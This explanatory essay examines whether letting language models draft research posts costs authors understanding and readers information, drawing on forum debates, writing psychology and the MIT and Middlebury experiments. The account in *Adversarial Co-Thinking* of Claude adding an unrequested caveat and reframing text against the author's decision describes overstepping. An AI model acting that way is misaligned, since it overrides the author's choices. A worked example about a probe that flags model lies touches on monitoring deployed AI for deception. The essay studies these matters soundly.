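# Writing as Thinking and AI-Drafted Research Posts

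## Two claims about who drafts a research post

A research post is an informal article, usually on a forum or blog, in which a researcher presents a result, argument or opinion without formal peer review by outside experts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write such posts. AI drafting means having a language model write most of a text's sentences from a prompt, notes or an outline, whoever edits them afterwards. Some researchers do this routinely and others refuse to. Their disagreement goes back to an older idea that people find out what they believe by trying to put it into sentences. If that is right, a researcher who hands over the drafting may give up part of the thinking too. Readers may also be wrong to take the post as a sample of the researcher's reasoning.

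### Why so much alignment research appears on forums

Alignment research is the study of how to make powerful AI systems act according to human values. Much of it appears as research posts on three websites.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his blog posts on how to reason better. The site is mainly about how people arrive at beliefs. In their guide for new users, the moderators describe rationality as a property of that process and truth as a property of the beliefs themselves. Users applaud each other for admitting mistakes and prefer "a 1% chance or lower" to "extremely unlikely". They vote posts up or down, and the moderators read every newcomer's first post before it goes live.

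The LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a stricter venue for specialists. By 2021, according to the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, though only 50 to 100 members could post without review. The Forum is much less strict about subject matter than about membership, and anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab is welcome. The software automatically copies every post to LessWrong, as the maintainers explain in the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, so the two sites share many readers.

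The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good they can. AI safety is one of the forum's regular subjects.

The AI Alignment Forum's maintainers argued that a young field without settled methods gains more from immediate publication, easy linking and ratings from many readers than from journals. Peer review also suits some of this work poorly. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, point to a shortage of suitable reviewers for certain kinds of alignment research, and to theoretical work that a machine-learning conference is unlikely to accept because it does not improve a score on a standard test. They write that forums avoid these problems but generally don't certify quality. Their remedy is a new journal with paid reviewers, the Alignment Journal. By the summer of 2026 its editors were inviting selected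 papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are important enough that leaving them out distorts a survey of AI safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, lists their omission among its limitations and calls them "central platforms" for certain communities.

A reader of a research post therefore has no referee's verdict, only the text, votes, comments and perhaps the author's reputation. The forums' customs encourage readers to rely on the text. In the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, the moderators ask authors to make clear what they believe, why they believe it and what would change their minds. Authors need no credentials and little polish. Many add an "epistemic status", a note at the top on how sure they are. These customs assume that a person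 holds the stated beliefs, so "I am about 70% confident" is useful to a reader only if somebody actually has that level of confidence.

### How much of the writing a model can do

AI help comes in degrees. At the low end, an author writes a draft, asks a model to criticise it and revises by hand, so every published sentence is still the author's own. In light editing, the model changes scattered words or sentences. Moderators at the EA Forum (2026) give the example of a non-native English speaker who asks a model to point out grammatical slips.

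Dictation cleaned up by a model is harder to classify. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), described his method in the comments under an announcement by LessWrong's moderators. He dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Google's Gemini model, along with samples of his past writing and instructions to keep his voice. Then he edits the result until he is happy with it. He said that most, but not all, of the phrasing is his. People who dictate change their minds halfway, go back to add to earlier points and leave themselves reminders, so a model that tidies the draft may do much more than remove filler words. Still, unlike someone who types a two-line request, the speaker has gone through the whole argument aloud.

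Heavy editing begins when the model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. In drafting from an outline, the author supplies bullet points and the model turns them into prose. The EA Forum's moderators describe a bad version, in which a user posts the output unedited, and a better one, in which a user talks an idea through and then goes back and forth between bullet points and essay over several rounds. The model contributes most in drafting from a one-line prompt, where the author names only a topic or a thesis and the model finds the arguments, examples and objections. Both kinds of drafting count as AI drafting, and so does heavy editing once most of the sentences are the model's.

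The model supplies more of the wording along this range, and usually more of the content, but either can increase without the other. A model may write every sentence from a ten-page outline in which the author has fixed every step of the argument. A model can also change what the author asserts with a small edit, such as replacing "may" with "will". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, decides what a model may write by the kind of sentence rather than the amount of help. Willison (2026) lets a model update his software's documentation, but he himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I".

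LessWrong's moderators require authors to mark off text that a model wrote or substantially revised, and the EA Forum's software labels posts by how much AI writing it detects.

### The author claim and the reader claim

In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026), Justis Mills, an editor who gives feedback on LessWrong drafts, summarizes the case against AI drafting as "human writing is evidence of human thinking". Mills observes that people who try to write about something they understand poorly produce a mess, and that it stays a mess until they sort out the underlying idea. Mills concludes that readers can take clear prose as a sign of refined thought. The observation about authors and the conclusion about readers are different claims that need different support.

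The author claim is that an author who does not draft understands the subject less well than one who does. As an argument it runs:

1. To draft a post, an author has to commit each step of the reasoning to a definite sentence.
2. Doing so exposes gaps and confusions that the author had not noticed, and the author must repair them before the text makes sense.
3. An author who has a model write the sentences skips much of this work, and reading the model's text does not make up for it.
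4. So that author tends to end up understanding the subject less well.

The argument depends most on the third step. Hardly anyone doubts that writing can expose a gap. But writing is only one form of externalisation, which means putting a thought into an outward form where people can inspect and correct it. Speech and whiteboard diagrams are others. A researcher who has defended an idea against three sceptical colleagues may have found most of the gaps already. The author claim holds only if drafting finds some gaps that conversation, experiment and a careful reading of the model's version all tend to miss.

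The reader claim is that an AI-drafted post tells readers less about what its author thinks and how well the author has thought it through:

1. Readers of a research post want to know what the author believes and how carefully the author reached it, as well as whether the statements in the post are true.
2. When authors write their own sentences, the clarity of the prose, the placing of the hedges and the choice of what to stress all depend on the author's thinking, and readers can infer something about that thinking from them.
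3. A model can produce clear, well-hedged prose from a muddled idea as easily as from a sound one.
4. So readers can infer less about the author from an AI-drafted post.

Mills finds AI prose tedious to read, but the argument doesn't depend on its being bad. As models write better, prose becomes an even less reliable guide to whether an idea is sound, because muddled ideas look more like sound ones.

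### Why one claim can hold without the other

Suppose a researcher has spent a year on an experiment, has given four talks about it, and can answer any question a colleague asks. She gives a model her slides and a page of notes, checks that every statement in the result is correct, and publishes it. Drafting the post by hand might have taught her a little more, but she almost certainly understands the subject already. The loss falls mainly on her readers, because a stranger can't tell her post from one by somebody who barely understood the slides they gave the model.

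A student might write five drafts by hand, notice in the third that his main argument is circular, and rebuild it. If he posts the result under an unfamiliar name on a forum where models have drafted many equally fluent posts, his readers can't know that he understands his subject far better than he did a month earlier. They may even suspect him of using a model. In the comments on Mills's essay, one writer who had set up a keyboard shortcut for the long dash in 2015 was dismayed to hear that readers now take the dash as a sign of AI text. Another commenter replied that he did read less attentively when he saw one in the work of a writer he didn't know.

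The reader claim would still hold even if drafting taught authors nothing. Clear prose is informative as long as confused people cannot write it unaided. The author claim is about whether the struggle to write cures their confusion.

A remedy for one loss may therefore do nothing for the other. A label that discloses AI drafting helps readers decide how to take a post, but it doesn't give the author the understanding they would have gained by drafting it. An author who drafts privately by hand and then publishes a model's rewrite keeps whatever drafting teaches, but this doesn't help readers.

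### The reply: thinking and writing sentences are separable

Defenders of AI drafting deny that researchers have to do their thinking while drafting. Łukasz Stafiniak, who blogs about philosophy of mind, and the model Claude wrote *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (2026) in reply to Mills. It calls thinking and writing sentences "genuinely separable activities" that had to go together only while there was no alternative. The strongest short version of the defense is that researchers think by reading, arguing, calculating and running experiments, and then use prose to communicate the result. Time saved on writing can go to ideas. Some posts would also never exist without AI drafting, because their authors have no time to write them or struggle to write in English.

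This objection to the author claim amounts to saying that drafting is one of many ways to find a gap, and a laborious one. In response to the reader claim, defenders of AI drafting tend to question whether readers should care about the author's mind at all. A commenter on the EA Forum's policy wrote that the quality of the ideas is what matters and that who does the typing is irrelevant. The commenter added that busy senior researchers have long talked a subject through with junior colleagues who then write the article. The comparison is fair, but a junior colleague who does not follow a step can ask, and the senior researcher then has to explain it, whereas a model will often write a plausible sentence instead of asking.

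### What evidence would count

An experiment could test the author claim by randomly assigning people to draft a text themselves or have a model draft it, then examining them later without the text. Random assignment matters because people who choose AI drafting may differ from the rest in skill, interest or spare time. The questions should ask participants to find a flaw in the argument, answer an objection or apply the idea to a new case, since people can remember their own sentences without understanding the subject. To test the reply fairly, the experiment should also let the AI-drafting group spend the hours they save on the subject itself. If they then did as well as the others, that would count against the author claim. If they stopped early instead, it would seem doubtful that the saved effort goes to ideas, as the reply promises.

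Testing the reader claim requires an independent measure of the thinking behind each text, for example from questioning the author or having experts judge the underlying work. That would allow an estimate of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable clear prose is if the author thought carefully than if the author did not. If, for illustration, 60% of careful thinkers and 20% of careless ones write clear posts unaided, the ratio is three, and clear prose is evidence of careful thought. If both groups use a model and 90% of each publish clear posts, the ratio falls to one and clear prose is no evidence either way. A more direct check would be to go through an AI-drafted post with its author sentence by sentence and count the statements the author would not defend.

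Readers' impressions of AI prose are weaker evidence than they seem. One commenter on Mills's essay pointed out that people who believe they can always spot AI prose never hear about the prose that fooled them. He compared them to listeners who were sure they could tell an MP3 from an uncompressed recording, and he wanted blind tests, in which readers judge a text without knowing who or what wrote it. Such tests would settle whether AI prose is as recognisable or as tiresome as its critics believe, but they would not refute the reader claim. If readers cannot tell which posts a model drafted, they cannot discount only those posts, so they will also trust everyone who writes their own posts somewhat less.

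## An abstract rewritten by hand: how drafting reveals gaps

Justis Mills based the advice in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* partly on a job from the same week, revising an academic paper's abstract to satisfy its reviewers. Several more papers were waiting, and the project's owner had encouraged Mills to use AI to meet the deadlines, so Mills gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments and asked for a new abstract. The result looked good. Mills still wrote another one from scratch, and only then noticed that Claude's version included unnecessary material and stressed minor points. Claude raised two small objections to Mills's abstract. Mills agreed with one and fixed the problem without using Claude's wording.

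Writing an abstract is mostly deciding what to leave out. A writer with a 200-word limit has to ask whether each sentence is important enough to include, while a reader can agree with every sentence of the finished abstract without considering this. That probably explains why Mills found faults of selection and emphasis rather than errors of fact.

Mills had only skimmed Claude's version, which weakens the story as evidence. Half an hour of careful reading might have revealed the same faults. Mills was also the only judge of both abstracts. So the case supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that drafting can reveal faults a quick look misses. But a busy author is likely to give only a quick look to a text that already seems fine.

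### How a sentence exposes a gap

An idea can feel complete while parts of it are missing, because someone can think about it without looking at every part. Writing forces them to examine more of it. For example, someone may believe for months that two things are "connected". To write it down, they have to choose whether one causes the other, predicts it or just tends to accompany it, and they may find that they don't know.

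The writer also has to put the claims in order. In the head, each claim can seem to support the others, but on the page one must come first, and the writer has to decide which of the others depend on it. This often exposes circular arguments. It also often exposes missing steps, because the writer starts to write "therefore" and sees that the previous sentence doesn't justify the next one. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth, who writes a column on AI tools in science, describes this happening with the aims page of a grant proposal. The logic seemed sound until the applicant wrote it down. Rearranging it broke something else, and after an hour it became clear that the problem was in the idea rather than the wording.

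Finally, a written draft stays the same between readings, so its author can compare it with what they meant to show. The essayist and programmer Paul Graham does this by reading as a stranger who knows only what is on the page, and he usually finds something incorrect or incomplete (*Putting Ideas into Words*, 2022). He often spends two weeks on an essay and rereads drafts 50 times. He estimates that half the ideas in a finished essay come to him while he is writing it.

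A writer can make a definite claim, arrange the argument neatly and satisfy a stranger reading it, and still reach a false conclusion. Drafting mostly reveals vagueness, gaps and contradictions, which show on the page, and is much worse at revealing a bad measurement.

### Writing as problem solving

Psychologists have two main accounts of why new ideas turn up during drafting, and they have different implications for AI drafting.

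Linda Flower and John Hayes recorded people composing aloud and asked them to say everything that came to mind, including false starts and abandoned sentences. In *Writing as Problem Solving*, Hayes and Flower (1980) concluded from such recordings that writers work towards goals and that the writing may change those goals. They divided the work into planning, "translating" (putting ideas into words) and reviewing. Writers switch between these activities rather than finishing one before starting the next. In the middle of a sentence, a writer may have to stop, find a new idea, fit it in and judge the result before going on.

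Pat Thomson, who blogs about academic writing, traces the phrase "writing as thinking" partly to a paper that Flower and Hayes published in 1981. In *the process of writing*, Thomson (2026) explains that the writer puts something down, sees that it isn't quite right, and uses the failure to set a better goal. For example, a researcher who sets out to show that a method works may notice that a sceptical reader would want to know when it fails. The new goal is to show where the method works, which takes thought that the researcher hadn't planned to do. In this account, discovery comes from trying to meet a reader's needs. Thomson adds that Flower and Hayes did not deal with collaboration or with writing across languages, two situations in which people now turn to a model.

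### Writing as forming knowledge

David Galbraith, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, thinks this account leaves out where ideas come from. Hayes and Flower assumed that writers retrieve ideas from memory and then rework them. Galbraith proposed in 1999 that people form many of their ideas while writing, rather than retrieving them ready-made.

In *The Work of Writing*, Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) use a small artificial neural network from the psychology of memory to show how this could work. Given "canary" and "can", the network outputs "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It computes this output from the strengths of its connections, which training has adjusted to fit all the facts it was trained on. The sentence "a canary can fly" isn't stored in any part of the network. Galbraith suggests that a person's understanding of a topic is similarly spread over a great many connections,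 and that the person can inspect it only by producing sentences from it.

One sentence can't hold everything a topic brings to mind, so the first attempt captures only part of it. In Galbraith's model, this sentence feeds back into the network and damps the content it has already expressed. The next attempt draws more on what is left, which may include qualifications and even contradictions. In an example Galbraith and Baaijen made up, a student explains why a balance beam tips. The student writes that a greater weight on one side makes it tip that way, then adds that this holds if the weights are in the same place. Then it occurs to the student that a weight nearer the centre might not tip the beam, and that both weight and distance may matter. The student understood all of this in some sense beforehand but had never put it together.

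The example is invented, but it resembles something Perry Klein observed in 2004, when university students thought aloud while writing explanations of simple scientific demonstrations. Among the students whose explanations improved, a substantial minority wrote one explanation and immediately rejected it without any explicit reasoning.

Galbraith accepts that writers also solve problems in the way Hayes and Flower described. Galbraith and Baaijen think that good writing needs both processes but that the two interfere with each other, since a writer who keeps to a planned structure can't also follow each new thought. They tested this by recording people's keystrokes. Before writing, some participants summed up their view in a single sentence and others made an outline. In the single-sentence group, people who wrote spontaneously, with short pauses between sentences and a lot of rewording as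 they went, reported larger gains in understanding. The outline group reported fairly small gains. Reorganising the whole text while writing was also associated with greater understanding, but spontaneous writing was associated with worse texts.

These results call for some caution because participants rated their own understanding, and people can feel that they understand something better when they don't. Most of the research on this process also comes from Galbraith and his colleagues. They say that whether their proposed mechanism is correct remains an open question, and that ordinary sentence-by-sentence problem solving might explain the same findings.

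The difference between the theories matters most for authors who write an outline and have a model turn it into prose. If discovery comes mainly from deciding what readers need and organising the material for them, an author who has worked hard on the outline may keep most of the benefit. If Galbraith is right, the outline helps produce a good text, but the author has handed the model much of the work that produces new ideas. His findings also suggest that the draft that teaches its author most may be a poor one to publish. An author could therefore write a rambling draft by hand, learn from it, and only then have a model help reorganise it.

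### What Karnofsky and Graham claim for writing

Researchers who write to learn usually got the idea from experience rather than psychology. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, organises his research around writing and reads only to support it. His *Learning By Writing* describes the process in eight steps. After reading one to three prominent pieces on each side of a question, he writes down a bold answer, long before he feels qualified to have one. He then lists the weaknesses of his case, reads about the most important ones, and revises his answer or switches sides. He repeats this many times before asking other people for comments.

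His example is the claim that human life has gradually and consistently got better. In his first draft, he stated this plainly and dismissed the idea that hunter-gatherers had lived well. Writing it down showed him that the claim's weak point was the distant past, and that another chart about the last few centuries would hardly affect it. He then tried arguing the opposite, that farming had ruined a good way of life. He now thinks both versions are wrong.

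Karnofsky also reports that he constantly feels he knows what he thinks, then starts to write and finds he doesn't. This is good testimony for the author claim, though much of the benefit he describes comes from having a definite hypothesis to direct his reading. A model could write that hypothesis down for him, but it would be guessing at what he believed. He also accepts explaining the early hypothesis in conversation instead of writing it down.

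Graham goes much further, arguing that if writing about an idea always makes it more precise and complete, then nobody who hasn't written about a topic has fully formed ideas about it. The premise is plausible for many topics, but the conclusion is less damning than it sounds. Graham accepts that the best way to explore ideas about architecture is presumably to construct buildings. By the same reasoning, someone who has written ten essays on architecture but built nothing also lacks fully formed ideas about it. By this standard almost everybody's ideas are incomplete, and writing is one of several things that would improve them.

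Graham also counts it as writing when he composes a paragraph in his head, as he sometimes does while walking, because he is choosing the words. This makes his position more reasonable, and it shows that he values composing sentences. A researcher who dictates an argument in full sentences does much of what Graham means by writing, and far more of it than one who gives a model five bullet points.

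### Three strengths of the thesis

The slogan "writing is thinking" can mean at least three things. Literally, it means that writing and thinking are the same activity. *Writing is thinking*, a 2025 editorial in Nature Reviews Bioengineering, defended human-written scientific papers and warned that scientists who hand over the whole writing process lose a chance to reflect on their field. The title of Kyle Munkittrick's essay *Writing Is Not Thinking* states the opposite view.

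Munkittrick is right that writing isn't literally thinking. People play chess in their heads, and they can fill in a routine form with hardly a thought. But this does little to weaken the author claim. A researcher who stopped writing could still end up thinking less, much as someone who sells a bicycle may get less exercise.

A weaker version is that writing is the best aid to thinking. Graham comes close to this when he calls writing a stricter test than talking. A writer has to settle on one sequence of words, can't rely on tone of voice, and can go over the words many more times than would be normal in conversation. These are good reasons to think writing can be a stricter test, but most people don't reread a draft 50 times. Experiments on explaining give little support to the idea that writing is generally the best aid. In *Gaining from explaining*, a 2016 report on two experiments,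 students learned more from explaining a text to imaginary classmates on video, but not from explaining it in writing. In *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2021) had 137 university students read a text about immunology and then explain it either aloud or in writing, and found no difference in learning between the two groups. In both cases, though, the students were explaining somebody else's material. Writing may help more when researchers are working out an argument of their own.

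The weakest version is that writing is one aid to thinking among several. Almost everyone can accept this, including people who let models draft their posts. It doesn't settle the author claim, because how much authors lose depends on how else they test their ideas. Someone who discusses the project with nobody may lose the only demanding test of the idea. So the author claim requires that authors who stop drafting don't replace it with something equally demanding, but it doesn't require writing to be the best aid for everyone.

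### Whether talk or dialogue with a model could do the same work

The most serious rival explanation for what drafting does is externalisation, the act of putting an idea into words, whether written or spoken. As Requarth sets out the argument, defending an approach at a lab meeting or explaining a project to someone from another field may expose the same gaps. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, for example, worked out ideas on long walks together. If externalisation is what helps, a conversation with a suitable AI system might work just as well as drafting.

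The argument for conversation between people is strong, because a colleague can raise an objection that the author would never find by rereading alone. But colleagues who share the author's assumptions fill in missing steps without noticing, and people rarely check what they said at the start of an hour against what they said at the end.

When a researcher develops an idea in conversation with a model, it matters a great deal which of them puts the idea into words. If she explains it at length and the model only asks what she means by a term or why one step follows from another, she is doing much the same work as she would in drafting, perhaps more. If she offers a half-formed thought, the model states it well, and she answers "yes, exactly", she has a statement she can inspect, but she didn't word it herself and may be agreeing to something slightly different from what she had in mind. A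 defence of one kind of dialogue therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Authors also find it hard to tell when they need to struggle with a sentence. Requarth points out that a writer who can't get a sentence right may be tired, may know the point but lack the words, or may have a gap in the reasoning. All three feel frustrating, but only the third involves useful thinking, and the writer can usually identify it only afterwards. He cites research in which people learned to recognise painters' styles. They did far better when the painters were mixed, yet 78% thought that studying one painter at a time had worked as well or better. Requarth has written professionally for 15 years, and he still sometimes accepts a serviceable paragraph from a model and realises much later that he never worked out what he thought.

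This is a problem for the advice to do the thinking first and let a model do the writing, because authors have to judge when the thinking is finished. It doesn't prove that they usually judge wrongly. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has direct evidence of what happens to working scientists who hand over their writing, and he doubts anyone could run the decade-long trial needed to get it.

### Writing down "our probe detects deception"

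An invented example from alignment research shows how much a single sentence can matter. A probe is a small program that uses a language model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether the model is lying. Suppose a researcher asks one model factual questions, instructing it to answer half truthfully and lie about the rest. She trains a probe on the results. On new questions, the probe catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest answers. Her note for a research post reads: "Our probe detects deception. 95% caught, 5% false alarms. Could monitor deployed models."

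She believes the note, but when she tries to turn it into a precise sentence, she gets stuck on "deception". The model gave false answers because she had told it to, so it deceived nobody. The probe might be responding to an intention to mislead, to false statements, or to the instruction itself. She could ask the model for deliberately wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz and see whether the probe flags those too, but she hasn't.

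The word "detects" is also a problem, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common lies are. In her experiment, half the answers were lies. If a deployed model lied once in a thousand replies, then in 100,000 replies the probe would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 4,995 honest replies, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. She also has to say what the probe adds, because her questions have known answers, and anyone who knows them could spot the lies by reading the replies.

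Then she comes to "could monitor deployed models" and looks for the sentence that should go before it. There she would have to claim that a probe trained on lies a model was told to tell also catches lies it tells without instruction, but she has no evidence for this. She can instead write, "When we told one model to lie about facts it knew, our probe caught 95% of the lies and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest answers." This claim is narrower, and she now has at least two experiments to run.

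A colleague could have raised all these points in ten minutes. A writer notices them while drafting only if they already know enough to see the problem. A researcher who has never thought about how rare lies might be could write "detects" without hesitating.

Now suppose she gives the note to a model and asks for a paragraph. It could write, "We introduce a probe that reliably detects deceptive behaviour in language models, offering a promising route to monitoring deployed systems." That sentence treats lying on instruction as deceptive behaviour and extends a result from one model to language models in general. It also calls the probe reliable without addressing the question about false alarms, and suggests using it for monitoring without mentioning the missing step. The model could also write a more cautious version, saying that further work should establish how well the result generalises.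 That would be more accurate, but the researcher could still publish it without understanding what the further work is or why her result depends on it.

The note doesn't show whether she compared the probe with a reader of the replies. The model can leave the comparison out, which she may not notice, or invent one, which she probably will. A good model may instead reply with a question, which is more likely if the author invites questions before requesting any prose.

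*Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) calls settlement "early" when an adequate answer from a model interrupts a writer who is still trying to organise the material. This is the risk in the first case, where the researcher may stop at the cautious sentence about the probe because it is acceptable, before she thinks of the quiz experiment. Early settlement isn't inevitable. Mills had Claude's version of the abstract and still saw its faults, but only after setting it aside and starting again.

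A model's hedges are especially easy to adopt, since they make an author look careful. *Adversarial Co-Thinking* (2026) is a researcher's account of writing a paper with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Claude added an unrequested caveat to the author's judgement that human feedback had improved the paper, and elsewhere reorganised the text around a framing the author had decided against. The author noticed both changes, but someone with less settled views might have mistaken the caveat for their own doubt.

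What a model can safely take over depends on what the author has already worked out. *Procedural Collapse* (2026) distinguishes work that changes the writer's understanding from work that doesn't, such as formatting citations or correcting the grammar of a paragraph the writer composed. The distinction is useful, but the same edit can be either kind. If our researcher knows that she tested only one model, changing "models" to "a model" corrects a slip. If she had never considered the difference, the edit settles a question about her research before she has thought about it.

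Checking the model's paragraph afterwards takes work too. In interviews with six academic writers for *LogicTree* (2026), a study of writing tools, one complained of often spending more time understanding the AI's text than developing ideas. Another, who builds a structure piece by piece, has to break down the block of text that the AI supplies. An author who checks thoroughly may learn much of what drafting would have taught, but loses some of the time that AI drafting was supposed to save.

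The researcher could instead write her own sentence about the probe and ask the model what is wrong with it. She would probably hear within seconds about false alarms and lies told on instruction. Mills recommends this kind of help but warns that when an argument is muddled enough, a model asked to find holes in it will make up more or less random problems, and the author will add a hedge against each. An author needs a definite claim to judge which objections matter. Once she has written her sentence, the researcher can see that the quiz experiment could overturn it and that a complaint about her choice of factual questions probably couldn't.

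## The MIT essay experiment and classroom trials: what writers retain

The best-known experiment bearing on the author claim comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which went viral that summer. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote short essays and interviewed them immediately afterwards. The team proposed that people who rely on a model build up "cognitive debt", meaning that they save effort now but think less well later.

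### How the MIT experiment worked

The team recruited 60 adults, most of them students, from five universities around Boston. Fifty-five completed the three main sessions, and the paper reports on 54 of them. The team had randomly assigned these 54 to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), another could use any website but no AI, and the third had no tools. In each session, participants chose one of three essay questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and had 20 minutes to write. One question was whether having too many choices is a problem. Everyone stayed in the same group for all three sessions, and the study took four months.

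Afterwards an interviewer asked each participant to quote a sentence from the essay without looking. In the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could do it correctly, compared with 15 in the search-engine group and 16 in the no-tool group. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small. But it shrank once participants expected the question. Four ChatGPT users failed in the second session and six in the third, compared with two in each of the other groups both times. Chance alone would produce a gap the size of the third session's more than one time in five.

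The result from the first session is the most solid in the paper, but it is weak evidence about the author claim. People tend to remember words they produced better than words they only read, and many of the ChatGPT users had pasted in sentences they never composed. An author can forget every sentence of a post and still defend its argument. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their main points, which would have been a much better test, but *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the paper doesn't report how well participants did.

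The interviewer also asked participants how much of the essay was their own. In the first session, 16 of the 18 people without tools claimed all of it, and by the third all 18 did. Among the ChatGPT users, nine claimed full ownership at first and three claimed none, and by the third session 12 claimed full ownership. Only six people in the search-engine group claimed full ownership in the first session, fewer than in the ChatGPT group, though none of them claimed no ownership. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret the ChatGPT users' answers as a sign that they felt less in charge of their own thinking. Stanković and colleagues raise a simpler explanation, that the answers were accurate. Someone who pasted in half an essay would be right to claim only the other half.

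### What the brain recordings can show

Participants wore a 32-electrode headset for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's faint electrical activity at the scalp. For each pair of electrodes, the team estimated how strongly the signal at one influenced the signal at the other, which they call connectivity. They did this separately for slow and fast brain rhythms. In the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second), they counted 79 significant connections for the no-tool group and 42 for the ChatGPT group. In the slower theta band, they counted 65 and 29. Total connectivity was up to 55% lower among the ChatGPT users in some low-frequency networks, and the search-engine group was in between.

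These counts are less informative than they look. A "significant connection" is one where the signal was reliably stronger in one group than the other, so the count doesn't measure how active anybody's brain was. The team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests at a time. With a 5% threshold and no correction, that many tests would produce about 50 significant results even if the groups were identical. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but their critics could not work out which tests were corrected. The critics also calculate that the design needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, since many studies accept 80%, but the study's 54 participants fell far short of it.

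Even if the difference in connectivity is real, most people would expect it, because writing an essay in 20 minutes with no help is hard work and having ChatGPT write it is not. Lower connectivity might also come from a different strategy, shifting attention or boredom. We can't tell from any of these explanations whether the writer learned less about the topic.

### The session in which people switched tools

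Eighteen people returned for an optional fourth session, where the team switched their conditions without warning. Nine people from the ChatGPT group wrote with no tools, and nine from the no-tool group wrote with ChatGPT. Each chose a topic they had already written about. The switch could show whether a habit of using ChatGPT still affects people once the tool is gone.

The paper gives two opposite answers. In the results section, only one of the nine people now using ChatGPT quoted a sentence correctly, compared with seven of the nine who had just given it up. In the discussion section, Kosmyna and colleagues report the same figures the other way round and conclude that early reliance on AI may lead to shallow memory. If the results section is right, people forget sentences that ChatGPT wrote for them but can quote sentences as soon as they write their own. Only the discussion section's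 version suggests lasting harm. Stanković and colleagues noticed the contradiction, and until somebody resolves it, the quoting results can't support the idea of cognitive debt.

The brain recordings are weak evidence of a lasting difference. Former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the no-tool group had in its second and third sessions, but stronger connectivity than that group had in its first. The first session is arguably the fairer comparison, because the former ChatGPT users were also writing without tools for the first time in the experiment. The better evidence is that only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three questions they had answered earlier, while everyone from the no-tool group did. But recognising an essay question doesn't show that someone understands the subject. The session also had no group that kept its old tool, so nobody can separate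 the effect of switching from the effect of writing about the same topic twice.

Connectivity rose in the people who had written unaided and then got ChatGPT. Kosmyna told Education Week (2025) that this could mean "timing could be very important" when introducing such tools. Another possible explanation is that using a new tool was more stimulating than writing a fourth essay without one.

The team has been more cautious in public than much of the discussion of its work. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) reject the claim that language models make people "dumber" and ask journalists not to write about "brain damage". They released the paper before peer review to get feedback quickly, and they refer readers to its listed limitations, including the small local sample and the use of a single model. The FAQ appeared before the detailed statistical criticism and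 doesn't answer it. The paper calls its fourth-session findings preliminary, but its abstract concludes that over four months ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

### Writing in school lessons

Researchers were testing whether writing helps people learn long before chatbots could write for them. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, pooled 56 experiments on pupils in American school grades 1 to 12. (Graham is the education researcher Steve Graham, not the essayist Paul Graham.) In each experiment, some pupils wrote about the material as part of their lessons. The comparison pupils didn't write to learn, or in a few cases wrote less.

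On average, the pupils who wrote learned more by 0.30 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The gain was much the same in all three subjects and at all ages. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a German review of the research for teachers, estimates the effect at 0.42 for argumentative writing, the kind most like a research post. But that figure comes from seven experiments and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.67. The tests covered comprehension and application as well as recall. Clearing House Unterricht also warns that some of the experiments are of a type that tends to exaggerate effects.

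There is decent evidence that writing about a subject helps people learn it. The author claim also needs a comparison that these experiments didn't make, because nobody in the comparison classes was given a finished essay on the topic to check and hand in. Someone who checks an essay carefully may learn less than a pupil who writes one, but probably learns more than a pupil who does neither.

### Unaided tests after working with AI

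An experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont comes much closer. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and barred the rest from using it. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later they returned for a second test and essay, which they hadn't been told to expect, again without AI.

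On the immediate test, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) above its average of 50%. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI also rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Both results from the second session narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Rule-breaking may explain part of the first result, which falls to 0.15 without the students whose own reports showed they had broken the rules. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

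This result is weaker evidence against the author claim than it first appears. In the conversation logs, 56% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while only 29% asked it to draft. A research assistant sorted the students who used it by what they had done: 61% only worked alongside it, 9% only had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

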